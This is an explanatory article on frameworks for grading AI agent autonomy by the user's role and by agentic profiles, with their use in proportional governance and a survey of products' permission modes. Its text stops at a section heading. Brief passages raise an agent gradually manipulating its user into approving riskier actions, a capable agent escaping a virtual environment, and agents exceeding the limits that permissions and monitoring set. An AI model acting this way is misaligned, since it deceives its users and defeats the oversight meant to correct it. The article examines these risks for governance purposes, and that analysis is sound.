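# Levels of AI agent autonomy defined by user roles, and their use in proportional governance

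## What is an autonomous AI agent, and why grade its autonomy?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment to reach a goal. It may search the web, edit files, send messages or spend money, with a person approving each step or with nobody watching. Levels of autonomy rank agents by how far they operate without their users' involvement. Developers and regulators need a way to describe how independent an agent is so that they can match safeguards to it.

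The two most developed frameworks for grading an agent's autonomy come from papers published in 2025. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's remaining role, from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent's autonomy alongside its efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

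### Agents and users

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading AI companies still define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) directs its own processes and tool use. A program that takes a language model through a fixed list of steps and delivers a finished report would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

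Feng and colleagues define an agent broadly. They start from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, and add that the system must include at least one AI model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who compare seven definitions from computer science, use a narrower definition that requires goal-directed action of increasing complexity and impact, across several domains, with limited outside control. The broad definition is useful for grading autonomy because the lower levels of any scale would be empty if only highly independent systems counted as agents.

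The user is the person or AI system that makes the original request. It is usually a person, but in multi-agent systems it is often another AI system. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent replies with its own questions, it does not become the chatbot's user, because it did not start the exchange. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use the term "principal" for the party that directs or controls the agent. The two terms refer to the same party at low autonomy but begin to differ at high autonomy, where a person who can only watch after making a request is still a user but has little control.

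Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role in the interaction was. Some also misunderstood when they needed to take over. A scale that describes the user's role at each level would at least address that confusion.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. The definition refers to design because they hold that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and can give the same model different levels of autonomy even with the same tools and environment.

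Autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs tasks. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have high autonomy if the job is simple and clearly limited.

Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A software agent's agency depends heavily on its tools and is distinct from its autonomy. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums that nobody checks. It has high autonomy but low agency, because it can only do arithmetic. An agent that can browse the web, write to a database and send email, but asks its user for approval before each step, has far more agency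 and much less autonomy. Capability is a separate property, since either agent could do its tasks well or badly.

The two main frameworks use the word "agency" differently. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it is the umbrella term for all four of their dimensions, including autonomy, so more autonomy means more agency by definition. What Feng and colleagues call agency is closest to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy, an agent's power to change its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use the terms inconsistently, since "agency" is the subject of the sentence in which they explain autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control.

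"Autonomy" also has a competing sense. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, reports that many writers on AI agents use this definition. By that standard, a calculator agent that applies fixed rules has almost no autonomy, however long it runs alone. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, combine the two senses in their levels, which rise as the user gives less input and as the developers write less of the code. Independence from the user and independence from the developer may well tend to grow together, but they are different, and independence from the user bears most directly on who is supervising.

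### Three ways to define a level

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Engineers could not yet build fully independent robots, so the practical arrangement was supervisory control, in which a computer handled short stretches of the work under restricted conditions while a person monitored it remotely and occasionally stepped in to operate or reprogram it. Their ten-level scale grades such arrangements. In the form later researchers usually reproduce, the computer gives no help at the bottom level. Around the middle, it suggests one course of action and carries it out if the human approves. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the human.

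This scale describes what the machine does, and the human appears mainly as a condition on the computer's next move. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept that perspective but replaced the single rating with separate levels for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system might gather and sort evidence without human help but leave the decision and the action to a person, and a single rating would hide that difference. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, which is a reason to look at the human's role as well.

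The standard for road vehicles does look at it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its J3016 standard in January 2014, and a summary, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, lists among the standard's aims to make clear what role, if any, the driver has at each level. There are six, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise as follows:

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the driver does |
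|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Performs all driving tasks |
| 1 | Assists through a single automated system | Drives, with that assistance |
| 2 | Combines several automated functions | Must remain engaged |
| 3 | Handles all aspects of driving under certain conditions | Must be ready to take control |
| 4 | Performs all driving functions under specific conditions | Need not intervene under those conditions |
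| 5 | Performs all driving functions under all conditions | No driver needed |

The SAE levels depend partly on the machine's role and partly on the user's. The current version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), names three actors (the human user, the driving automation system, and the rest of the vehicle) and defines each level by the parts they play. The level applies to the feature in use, so a car with several features may operate at different levels depending on which one the driver has engaged. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that offers both a cautious mode and a hands-off one.

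The standard's definition of "role" also matters for agents. The version that SAE shares with the International Organization for Standardization, also titled *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines a role as the part the design expects an actor to play, regardless of what the actor does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level therefore depends on the roles assigned, and stays the same whether or not anyone carries them out.

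Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define levels by the role the machine plays. The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but it includes a table of six autonomy levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. They call the Sheridan and Parasuraman scales "computer-centric" and present their own as a scale of styles of interaction between people and AI. They argue that greater capability makes the higher levels possible but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. For example, people would still use ordinary cars after fully self-driving ones arrived, because learners would need to practise, examiners would need to test them, and sensors would fail in extreme weather.

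Feng and colleagues define a level by what the user does rather than what the AI does, so the two scales use some of the same words for different parties. Morris and colleagues' "consultant" is an AI that takes on substantial work, but only when a human calls on it. Feng and colleagues' "consultant" is a human (or another AI) whose opinion the agent seeks while the agent leads the work. "Consultant" therefore ranks below "collaborator" on Morris and colleagues' scale and above it on Feng and colleagues'. Morris and colleagues also use "agent" only for their top level, whereas Feng and colleagues call the software an agent at every level.

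Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy scale from the SAE levels. Like those levels, most of their grades state both what the system can do and what the principal must still do.

Which of these approaches is best depends on what the level is for. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) defends a scale of machine behaviour and objects that Morris and colleagues' levels describe human deployment choices and leave out the system's own capacity for self-direction. It makes a similar point about the "time horizon" reported by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete alone at a given success rate. A model that finished very long tasks on instruction but never started anything unprompted would be highly capable but, on this scale, minimally agentic. That distinction is fair for someone studying the nature of these systems,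 but a regulator has good reason to care about deployment choices, because developers can change them and rules can govern them.

A more troubling objection is that the choices may not hold. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) grades agents by what their architecture makes possible, in particular how far they could change the way their own system is organised, rather than by their permissions or behaviour. It compares such an agent to an employee who has full administrator access but, by policy, uses only a little of it. The argument is that nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will keep a capable agent below its architectural level. If that is right, a level that describes the user's intended role may overstate the control the user has. If developers can enforce restrictions, the intended role is more informative, because it identifies who should notice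 a mistake and what they can do about it. Much of the case for Feng and colleagues' approach therefore depends on whether restrictions can be enforced, which probably varies from one agent to another.

### Proportional governance

Proportional governance means making safeguards and legal duties stricter as a system's expected risk rises, where expected risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that identical standards for very different agents create "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". If a human must approve each action, for example, the calculator agent becomes useless, because it is meant to do thousands of sums unattended. If the rule requires only a log of activity, that may be enough for sums, but it gives little protection against an agent that can execute market trades worth millions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that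 the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already aim to match safeguards to risk, but they think both could take more account of what is new about agents.

Autonomy is an obvious basis for scaling oversight. An agent becomes more autonomous only as outside direction becomes weaker or less frequent, so fewer people are in a position to catch an error, and small errors can compound over many steps before anyone looks. But autonomy mostly affects how likely a mistake is to go uncorrected, while the severity of the mistake depends on the agent's powers and where it is working. Even if people agree that oversight should grow with autonomy, they still have to decide how. In medicine, for example, *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight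 should scale, or what level of review remains meaningful.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) shows one way to use autonomy levels to decide which safeguards an agent needs. It adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and treats the lowest two as low risk, the next two as medium and the highest as high. It also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data are. A score of 3 on any one dimension, or the highest autonomy level, is enough to make an agent high-risk. Low-risk agents need documentation and audit logs, medium-risk agents need additions such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and high-risk agents need measures such as third-party validation.

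Liu and colleagues chose that rule so that averaging could not hide one serious risk. It requires the most rigorous controls for an agent with full authority to execute transactions, even if the agent asks before each step. But it also requires them for the calculator agent, which can only add numbers, if its user can only watch. Exempting the calculator agent would mean letting weak powers offset high autonomy, and a single scale of autonomy does not record how weak an agent's powers are.

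## What does the user do at each of the five levels?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* numbers its five user roles from L1 (operator) to L5 (observer). Each role comes with controls, such as editing the agent's work or shutting the agent down, and these controls are often the clearest way to tell one level from the next.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that the developer sets an agent's level of autonomy by deciding when the agent must stop, what it asks, and what the user can do in reply. Some of these limits come from the model's behaviour and others from the interface. They do not think an agent becomes more autonomous simply by becoming more capable. They suggest that benchmarks have encouraged developers to concentrate on automation, because benchmarks usually score how accurately an agent finishes a task alone.

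On this view, a more capable model helps the user at every level. It gives an operator better suggestions and an observer a better finished report. Feng and colleagues think this distinguishes their levels from earlier scales, including Morris and colleagues', which they read as reserving powerful capabilities for the higher levels.

They accept that capability influences autonomy, and Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, think the influence is so strong that developers cannot treat the two separately in practice. Safin and Balta adapt the five levels for regulated work such as public administration, and argue that the fewer chances people have to correct an agent, the more its developers must restrict its powers to what the model can handle reliably alone. In one example, a public-sector system reads incoming documents, decides which office should deal with each,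 and emails it there. Its designers considered having an expert approve every classification before the email went out, but dropped that step as the classifier became more accurate. The system now consults an expert only when its confidence falls below a set threshold. Safin and Balta place the confident cases at L5 and the doubtful ones at L4.

People chose the level in that case, as Feng and colleagues would expect. They removed the approval step because the classifier had improved, but they could have kept it. A developer can always set autonomy lower than an agent's abilities allow. A developer can also set it higher, but the agent will then make mistakes that nobody is in a position to catch.

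### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues take a single agent through all five levels to show that the level can change while everything else stays the same. The agent's model can operate a computer through the screen about as well as OpenAI's 2025 Computer-Using Agent. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares an ordinary Windows or Mac computer with the user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Feng and colleagues offer the five versions as illustrations and do not recommend them as the best designs.

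| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | When the agent contacts the user | Controls the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User plans; agent does subtasks on request | When called on, or to suggest something | User manages the plan and invokes or approves actions |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both act | Often | Transfer of control in both directions; shared view of progress |
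| L3 | Consultant | Agent plans and does most of the work | To ask for expertise, preferences and direction | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | Agent plans and acts | When it meets a blocker or needs sign-off | Approval of consequential actions; adjustable conditions for asking |
| L5 | Observer | Agent plans and acts | Never | Emergency off-switch |

### L1: the user as operator

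An L1 agent follows what the user is doing on the computer and offers help with the task at hand. It makes no plan for the economics report, even if it could make a good one. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries about generative AI in the United States. While the user is reading a report, a click or keyboard shortcut brings up a summary, and if the user highlights a concept, the agent looks for related literature. When the user later downloads datasets and opens a code editor, the agent suggests code completions.

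The agent acts only when the user invokes it. It may propose an action unprompted, but must wait for approval before carrying it out. The user also makes any choice that depends on preference or judgement, such as which data sources to trust.

Feng and colleagues think L1 suits work that needs expertise, where an agent's mistakes would have serious consequences or the lack of a responsible person could cause legal trouble. It also suits people who are learning a skill and want help without having the job done for them. They gave Microsoft Copilot as one example in June 2025.

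The paper does not settle where the user's long-term planning ends and the short-term planning that any agent must do begins. Nor does it settle how an agent can detect that a decision depends on the user's preferences, or how it can stay helpful while declining to make such decisions. Both are hard to do. For example, an agent that suggests search queries about "economic impact" has already leaned towards jobs, productivity or investment, and the user may not notice that there was a choice.

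### L2: the user as collaborator

The L2 agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly, changing, deleting or adding steps. The user then divides the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. They work in parallel and keep each other informed. When a paywall stops the agent from reading an article, it tells the user, who lets it skip that one. Both add their findings to a shared document, where the user can rewrite anything the agent has contributed. If the agent gets stuck in a loop of searches or starts inventing references, the user can take over that task and finish it.

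An L2 user can edit the agent's work freely and take it over at any point. Both depend on a shared view of progress, because a user who takes over a half-finished search needs to know what the agent has already done.

At L2, the agent can handle longer and more complicated work than at L1, but it may be busy with its own task when the user wants it. L2 also involves the most communication of any level, so a poor interface does more harm than at other levels. Feng and colleagues recommend L2 where the agent is unreliable at some parts of a job, or where people benefit from doing some parts themselves. Someone learning a language, for example, gains more from practising than from having an agent produce full translations. Their examples of L2 include OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent whose name is unrelated to the operator role.

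The open design questions are about how the user and agent divide the work. New users don't know what the agent does well, so they find it hard to delegate at first, and designers need a way to shorten this learning period. Designers also need interfaces that make collaboration easy (or communication protocols, if the user is another AI system) and a rule for what the agent should do when the user takes over or changes its work.

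### L3: the user as consultant

At L3 the agent takes the lead over longer stretches of work. It proposes a broad review of the literature, closer reading of a few works, a set of research questions, and then a search for data to answer them. The user asks to see the research questions before any quantitative work begins, so the agent removes the data search from its plan. As it works, it asks which areas of the literature deserve more attention and checks with the user that its references are reliable. It collects its findings in a document that the user can comment on. The user can pause the agent, ask it to revise earlier work, and let it continue or repeat steps. Like an L2 agent, it also asks for information that only the user has, such as sign-in details.

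Unlike at L2, the user works through the agent. A collaborator can rewrite a bad paragraph, while a consultant has to explain what is wrong with it well enough for the agent to fix it. In the example, the user cannot take control.

The general definition is looser than the example, however. Feng and colleagues write only that there "may be no mechanism" for taking control at L3. L2 requires such a mechanism and L3 may have one, so an agent that has one could be at either level, depending on who leads the work. Someone classifying it has to judge how much the user actually shares in the planning, which is harder than checking for a takeover button.

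An L3 agent is only useful if it consults the user about the right things at the right time. It needs some idea of what the user knows and cares about, and of when to ask, since the same question may get a much better answer at one stage of the work than at another. Feng and colleagues expect that many L3 agents will need a training period with each user. L2 agents need one too, but an L3 agent has to do more of the learning itself. It is still an open question how the agent should time its requests, get good feedback, and respond when one requested change affects many others. For instance, if the user rejects a research question after the agent has analysed data for it, the agent has to work out how much of the later work is still valid.

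Feng and colleagues' examples of L3 agents, from June 2025, are Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent and GitHub Copilot Agent. They don't name a class of tasks for L3, though they do for the levels around it. Elsewhere, they suggest that guaranteeing that an agent will consult its user could help show that the agent is safe in some high-stakes settings.

### L4: the user as approver

The user of an L4 agent may have little to do after making the request. Before the work starts, the user can specify which actions need approval, such as any that involve a login screen. The agent then shows the user its plan, for information only, and starts work. It finds sources, asks for credentials where a site requires them, and ignores articles it still can't reach. It chooses and downloads datasets without asking. When an analysis tool needs an API key (a code that gives software access to a service), the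 agent asks the user for one and changes the analysis if the user has none. Before compiling the report, it asks the user to confirm that a casual, bullet-pointed document is acceptable, and offers other formats if it isn't.

An L4 agent contacts the user only about blockers, which Feng and colleagues take to include failures that stop the work, missing credentials, and consequential actions that need approval. Agents at lower levels also contact the user to collaborate or ask for advice.

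In the paper's example, the format of a report separates L4 from L3. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent has already chosen a format and only asks the user to confirm it. The example shows the difference between the roles well, but it doesn't fit easily with the rule about blockers, since using bullet points is hardly a consequential action. An agent that offers alternatives after a refusal is also close to consulting the user. The two levels seem to differ by degree, depending on how much the agent has decided before it asks.

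An L1 agent also needs the user's approval before acting on its own suggestions. But an L1 operator approves a step in a plan that they made themselves, while an L4 approver sees one step in the agent's plan and may never have read the rest. If an L4 user chose to approve every action, a permission prompt would come up before each step and the agent would look much like an L1 agent from the outside, even though it was still directing the work.

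Feng and colleagues recommend L4 for work that involves many low-stakes decisions, where constant questions would tire the user. They warn that an agent that stores passwords creates a security risk, and that greater autonomy gives attackers more ways in. Their examples include the commercial agents Manus and Devin.

Agents also have difficulty recognising which actions are consequential. Safin and Balta distinguish two ways of deciding when to stop. A checkpoint always halts the work at a predetermined step, however confident the agent is. An escalation happens when the agent judges that it cannot or should not continue. The user's instruction about login screens works like a checkpoint. Checkpoints only cover actions that somebody foresaw, while escalation can catch unexpected ones if the agent recognises them.

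The other open questions at L4 are about the user's attention. Users may approve requests without thinking. An agent whose objectives conflict with its user's might exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions.

### L5: the user as observer

An L5 agent does not need the user's involvement. Given the same request, it drafts a plan and changes it as it finds new material or meets obstacles. It writes research questions and revises them after more reading, downloads data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, and writes code to analyse the data and draw charts. It keeps its notes and results in one document, which it rewrites several times into a formal report. If something blocks it, it keeps trying solutions or finds a way to avoid the problem. The user can follow all this in activity logs and stop everything with an emergency off-switch, but cannot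 otherwise provide input or change the agent's course.

Feng and colleagues are wary of building L5 agents because they think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Errors compound, and the agent may use a great deal of resources to produce a poor result. They make an exception if developers can show that involving the user makes the result worse, for example because the material is too complex for the user to follow. They make another if the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where it cannot affect the outside world. One of their L5 examples, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft.

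The case for closed environments is stronger than the argument from complexity, as long as the environment really is closed, because that limits the harm a mistake can do. Users who cannot understand the material well enough to help will probably also struggle to see from the logs that something has gone wrong, which they need to do for the off-switch to be useful. Evidence that users' contributions lower the quality of a report is a good reason to stop asking for contributions, but a weaker reason to stop users from redirecting the agent, since people sometimes intervene because their needs have changed or because the agent is affecting someone else.

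Because the observer can do so little, designers still have to decide which monitoring tools would help a user know when to press the off switch, how the switch should work, and what happens afterwards. For instance, an agent that stops halfway through rewriting a database could leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

Other writers sometimes use the L5 label less strictly. In Safin and Balta's version, the human "monitors and can intervene". Their example is a supervisor who reviews the exceptions that an automated compliance check has flagged, and who can do much more than switch the agent off. Lassiter and Bent report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although Feng and colleagues listed two L5 systems in June 2025. A rule that mentioned L5 would have to specify which definition applies.

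A practical reason to loosen the definition is that many agents never need to ask the user for anything but still let the user interrupt and redirect them. These agents fit neither L4, which requires the agent to seek approval for consequential actions, nor L5, which rules out any user involvement beyond the off-switch. The levels combine how often the agent turns to the user with how much the user can do without being asked. Both decrease from L2 to L5 in the economics example, but developers can set them separately.

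### Where current products fall

Feng and colleagues gave each of their example products a single level. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the same scale to 30 widely used agents and found that most span more than one level. They worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user, spans L2 to L4. Within a single chat product, ordinary conversation may be L1 while a "deep research" feature runs at L3 to L5. Staufer and colleagues point out that users of such products may not anticipate when a request will lead to consequential real-world actions.

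Business software often has different autonomy levels for building an agent and for running it. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, a person works with the system at L1 to L3 to set up an agent, which may then run at L5 whenever a change in the data triggers it. The person who set it up may not be watching when it runs. Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, ranks at L4 to L5, and its user can't easily steer it while it carries out a request.

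The index also shows that products do not always have the controls their level requires. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four others, including Breeze, that could run autonomously. An off-switch is the one control that Feng and colleagues insist on at L5, though these four agents may have one that is not documented.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a single product that can cover most of the scale. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the settings that determine what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic doesn't use the five levels, so any match between them and the settings is approximate.

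In Manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This resembles L1 if the user is directing each step, but is closer to an L4 agent with very strict approval conditions if the user has handed over a whole task. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes changes without making them. From the approval screen, the user can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it, as at L2, or tell the agent what to change, as at L3.

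Auto mode removes most of the prompts. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and by default blocks actions such as mass deletions from cloud storage and changes to live systems. The software also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the prompts normally come back. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

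Auto mode is closest to L4, but the five roles do not describe it well. The human has given up most of the approver's work, but a classifier still checks many of the actions. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the classifier is not a user because it did not make the original request. A scale based only on the user's role would therefore place this agent close to one with no checks.

Another setting skips nearly all permission checks and comes with the instruction to use it only in isolated environments, which is close to Feng and colleagues' second exception for L5. It is not L5 in their strict sense, because someone watching in a terminal can still change the mode of a running session with a keystroke. An unattended run with the same setting comes much closer to L5, because nobody answers prompts and the software denies the few actions that would still need approval.

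These settings support the claim that autonomy is a design decision. Early versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, more recent versions start interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code in auto mode, unless something overrides it. Sessions still start in Manual mode, for example, for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. But capability also matters, much as Safin and Balta would predict, since auto mode is not available with Anthropic's older models.

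Microsoft made a different choice for GitHub Copilot, the coding agent in VS Code. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three permission levels. Manual, the default, asks the user to confirm any action not already approved. Assisted uses a language model to assess each action and refers doubtful ones to the user. The third level, Allow all, runs every action. A separate Autopilot mode also retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work. An L5 agent handles blockers the same way, although the Copilot user can still change the permission level during the session.

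Replit Agent, which builds software from written requests, was one of Feng and colleagues' L3 examples. In September 2025 Replit (2025) gave it four autonomy settings, from Low, which only carried out a list of tasks, to Max, which did all its own planning. In *Replit is listening*, a post on the company's forum, Michele explained that users had found the latest version too autonomous, doing more work than they wanted. The settings described how much the agent would do but left unclear what the user could do while it worked. Replit's current documentation instead offers Free, Power and Max modes, which trade cost against capability.

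## What does an agentic profile record that one scale leaves out?

Two agents can leave their users with the same role and still differ in most other ways a regulator might care about. An agent that adds numbers unattended and one that trades shares unattended may both be at L5, the observer level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record such differences in an agentic profile, which rates each agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy (A), efficacy (E), goal complexity (GC) and generality (G). They keep the four ratings separate, so a profile is written as a code such as A.3/E.1/GC.2/G.1.

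The framework first appeared as a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature* published it on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. The *Nature* abstract, which the research-curation site The Living Library reproduces, has the same four dimensions as the preprint. Its last sentence is a little more confident, offering policymakers "guidance for effective AI governance" rather than the preprint's "opportunity to develop governance approaches". The grades, the efficacy matrix and the example ratings discussed below come from the preprint.

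### The four dimensions

Autonomy, for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is the range of roles, contexts and tasks in which it works well. Three of the four have a simple ladder of grades:

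| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Cannot do a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take control | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
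| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Works across most human cognitive domains |
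| 5 | Does all tasks with no oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | Does every human cognitive task |

They think full autonomy (A.5) is undesirable because the principal loses control, but they make an exception for a system whose efficacy is wholly contained, whose capabilities are significantly limited and which is robustly aligned (roughly, it reliably does what people want). Nobody could apply that exception from the autonomy grade alone, which shows why they want more than one rating. They also attach different safeguards to each dimension.

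Researchers can vary the dimensions one at a time in hypothetical scenarios. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which took its definition of an agent from the framework before *Nature* published it, reports experiments on how people judge what caused an outcome. The scenarios varied the AI's autonomy but kept its efficacy, goal complexity and generality the same. Real products rarely change in only one dimension, because better reasoning tends to raise several ratings together.

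Goal complexity is the hardest of the four to define. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from the intuition that switching off a light is easier than choosing an interest rate for a national economy. They compare a goal to a maze, which becomes more complex as the route gets longer, the junctions offer more choices, and more things have to happen in parallel. A goal is also more complex if it involves trade-offs or requires the agent to achieve one thing while preventing another. A drone faces trade-offs, for example, when it must search a wide area while saving energy and avoiding hazards.

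Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to measure goal complexity. One is plan length, which measures the tasks an agent can reliably complete by the time or steps a human would need for them. Another is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. These two measures can give opposite results. The rules of Go fit on a page, so "win this game" has a short description, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite that number as one of the hardest parts of the problem that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, had to solve. They still give AlphaGo only GC.2, because it pursues a single goal. The grades therefore seem to depend more on how many parts a goal has and how they fit together than on how hard the goal is to reach.

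Their attempt to link the grades to computational complexity is less helpful. In a footnote they associate GC.5 with undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case, so an assessor could not use the association as a literal test for software.

The generality scale has a different weakness. As Lassiter and Bent point out, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to Morris and colleagues' division of systems into narrow and general, and replace it with five grades. But Morris and colleagues also specify how well a system must perform, for instance better than half of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require "mastery" at G.1 and G.2 and successful operation at G.3 and G.4, but set no threshold for either. Two assessors could therefore agree about everything an agent had done and still disagree about its generality.

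### How the efficacy matrix works

An agent's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters to human life and well-being. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade these two factors separately, then combine them.

An agentic profile distinguishes four levels of causal impact and three types of environment. At the observation-only level, an agent changes nothing. Constrained impact, also called "minor", is local and temporary. Intermediate impact is substantial and lasting and affects several parts of the environment, while comprehensive impact approaches full control. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and someone can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, it acts on tangible objects without human help, and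 the changes persist.

| Environment | No impact (observes only) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated, through people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments count as 0, 1 and 2, then every grade above E.0 in the matrix is the sum of the two numbers. For example, intermediate impact (2) in a physical environment (2) gives E.4. An agent that only observes changes nothing, so it gets E.0 in any environment.

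One step of impact therefore counts the same as one step of environment, and E.3 can describe three very different agents. An agent that can rewrite every rule of a sealed video game gets E.3 for full control of a simulation. An assistant whose advice leads people to make lasting changes across a company gets E.3 for intermediate impact through human intermediaries. A robot that can only open and close one door gets E.3 for slight impact on the physical world.

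Kasirzadeh and Gabriel defend one of these ties, saying that a constrained physical agent can match an intermediate agent in a mediated environment because the physical setting amplifies what little it can do. The tie with the simulation is harder to accept. If the video game is sealed, even total control over it harms nobody outside. Adding the two scores allows more control to make up for a lack of consequences, which could be avoided by multiplying them and scoring the simulation at zero.

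Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention safety researchers' worry that a highly capable agent might escape from a virtual environment, and the extra grades could serve as a safety margin against this risk. But the right margin would depend on the chance of escape, which the matrix leaves out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do describe the grades as heuristics, and suggest that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

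An agent with read-only access to its sources can still rate above E.0 if people may act on what it reports. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has read-only access to outside sources, but officials read the briefings and may act on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give E.2 to ChatGPT-3.5, which likewise affects the world only through what people do with its text. By that precedent, the legislation monitor should get at least E.2, and E.0 would apply only to systems whose observations reach nobody.

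For a more exact measure of causal impact, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information I(A; S) between an agent's actions A and its later sensor readings S, taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different futures that the agent can tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call a positive value below 0.33 constrained, one from 0.33 up to 0.67 intermediate, and anything higher comprehensive.

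Empowerment measures how much choice an agent has, but not how serious the consequences are. An agent that can only delete a database or leave it alone has two possible futures, which amount to at most one bit of information. The same is true of an agent that can only switch a lamp on or off. The type of environment has to account for this difference, but the preprint's three types do not include the environment in which a live database runs.

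### Where a deleted database fits

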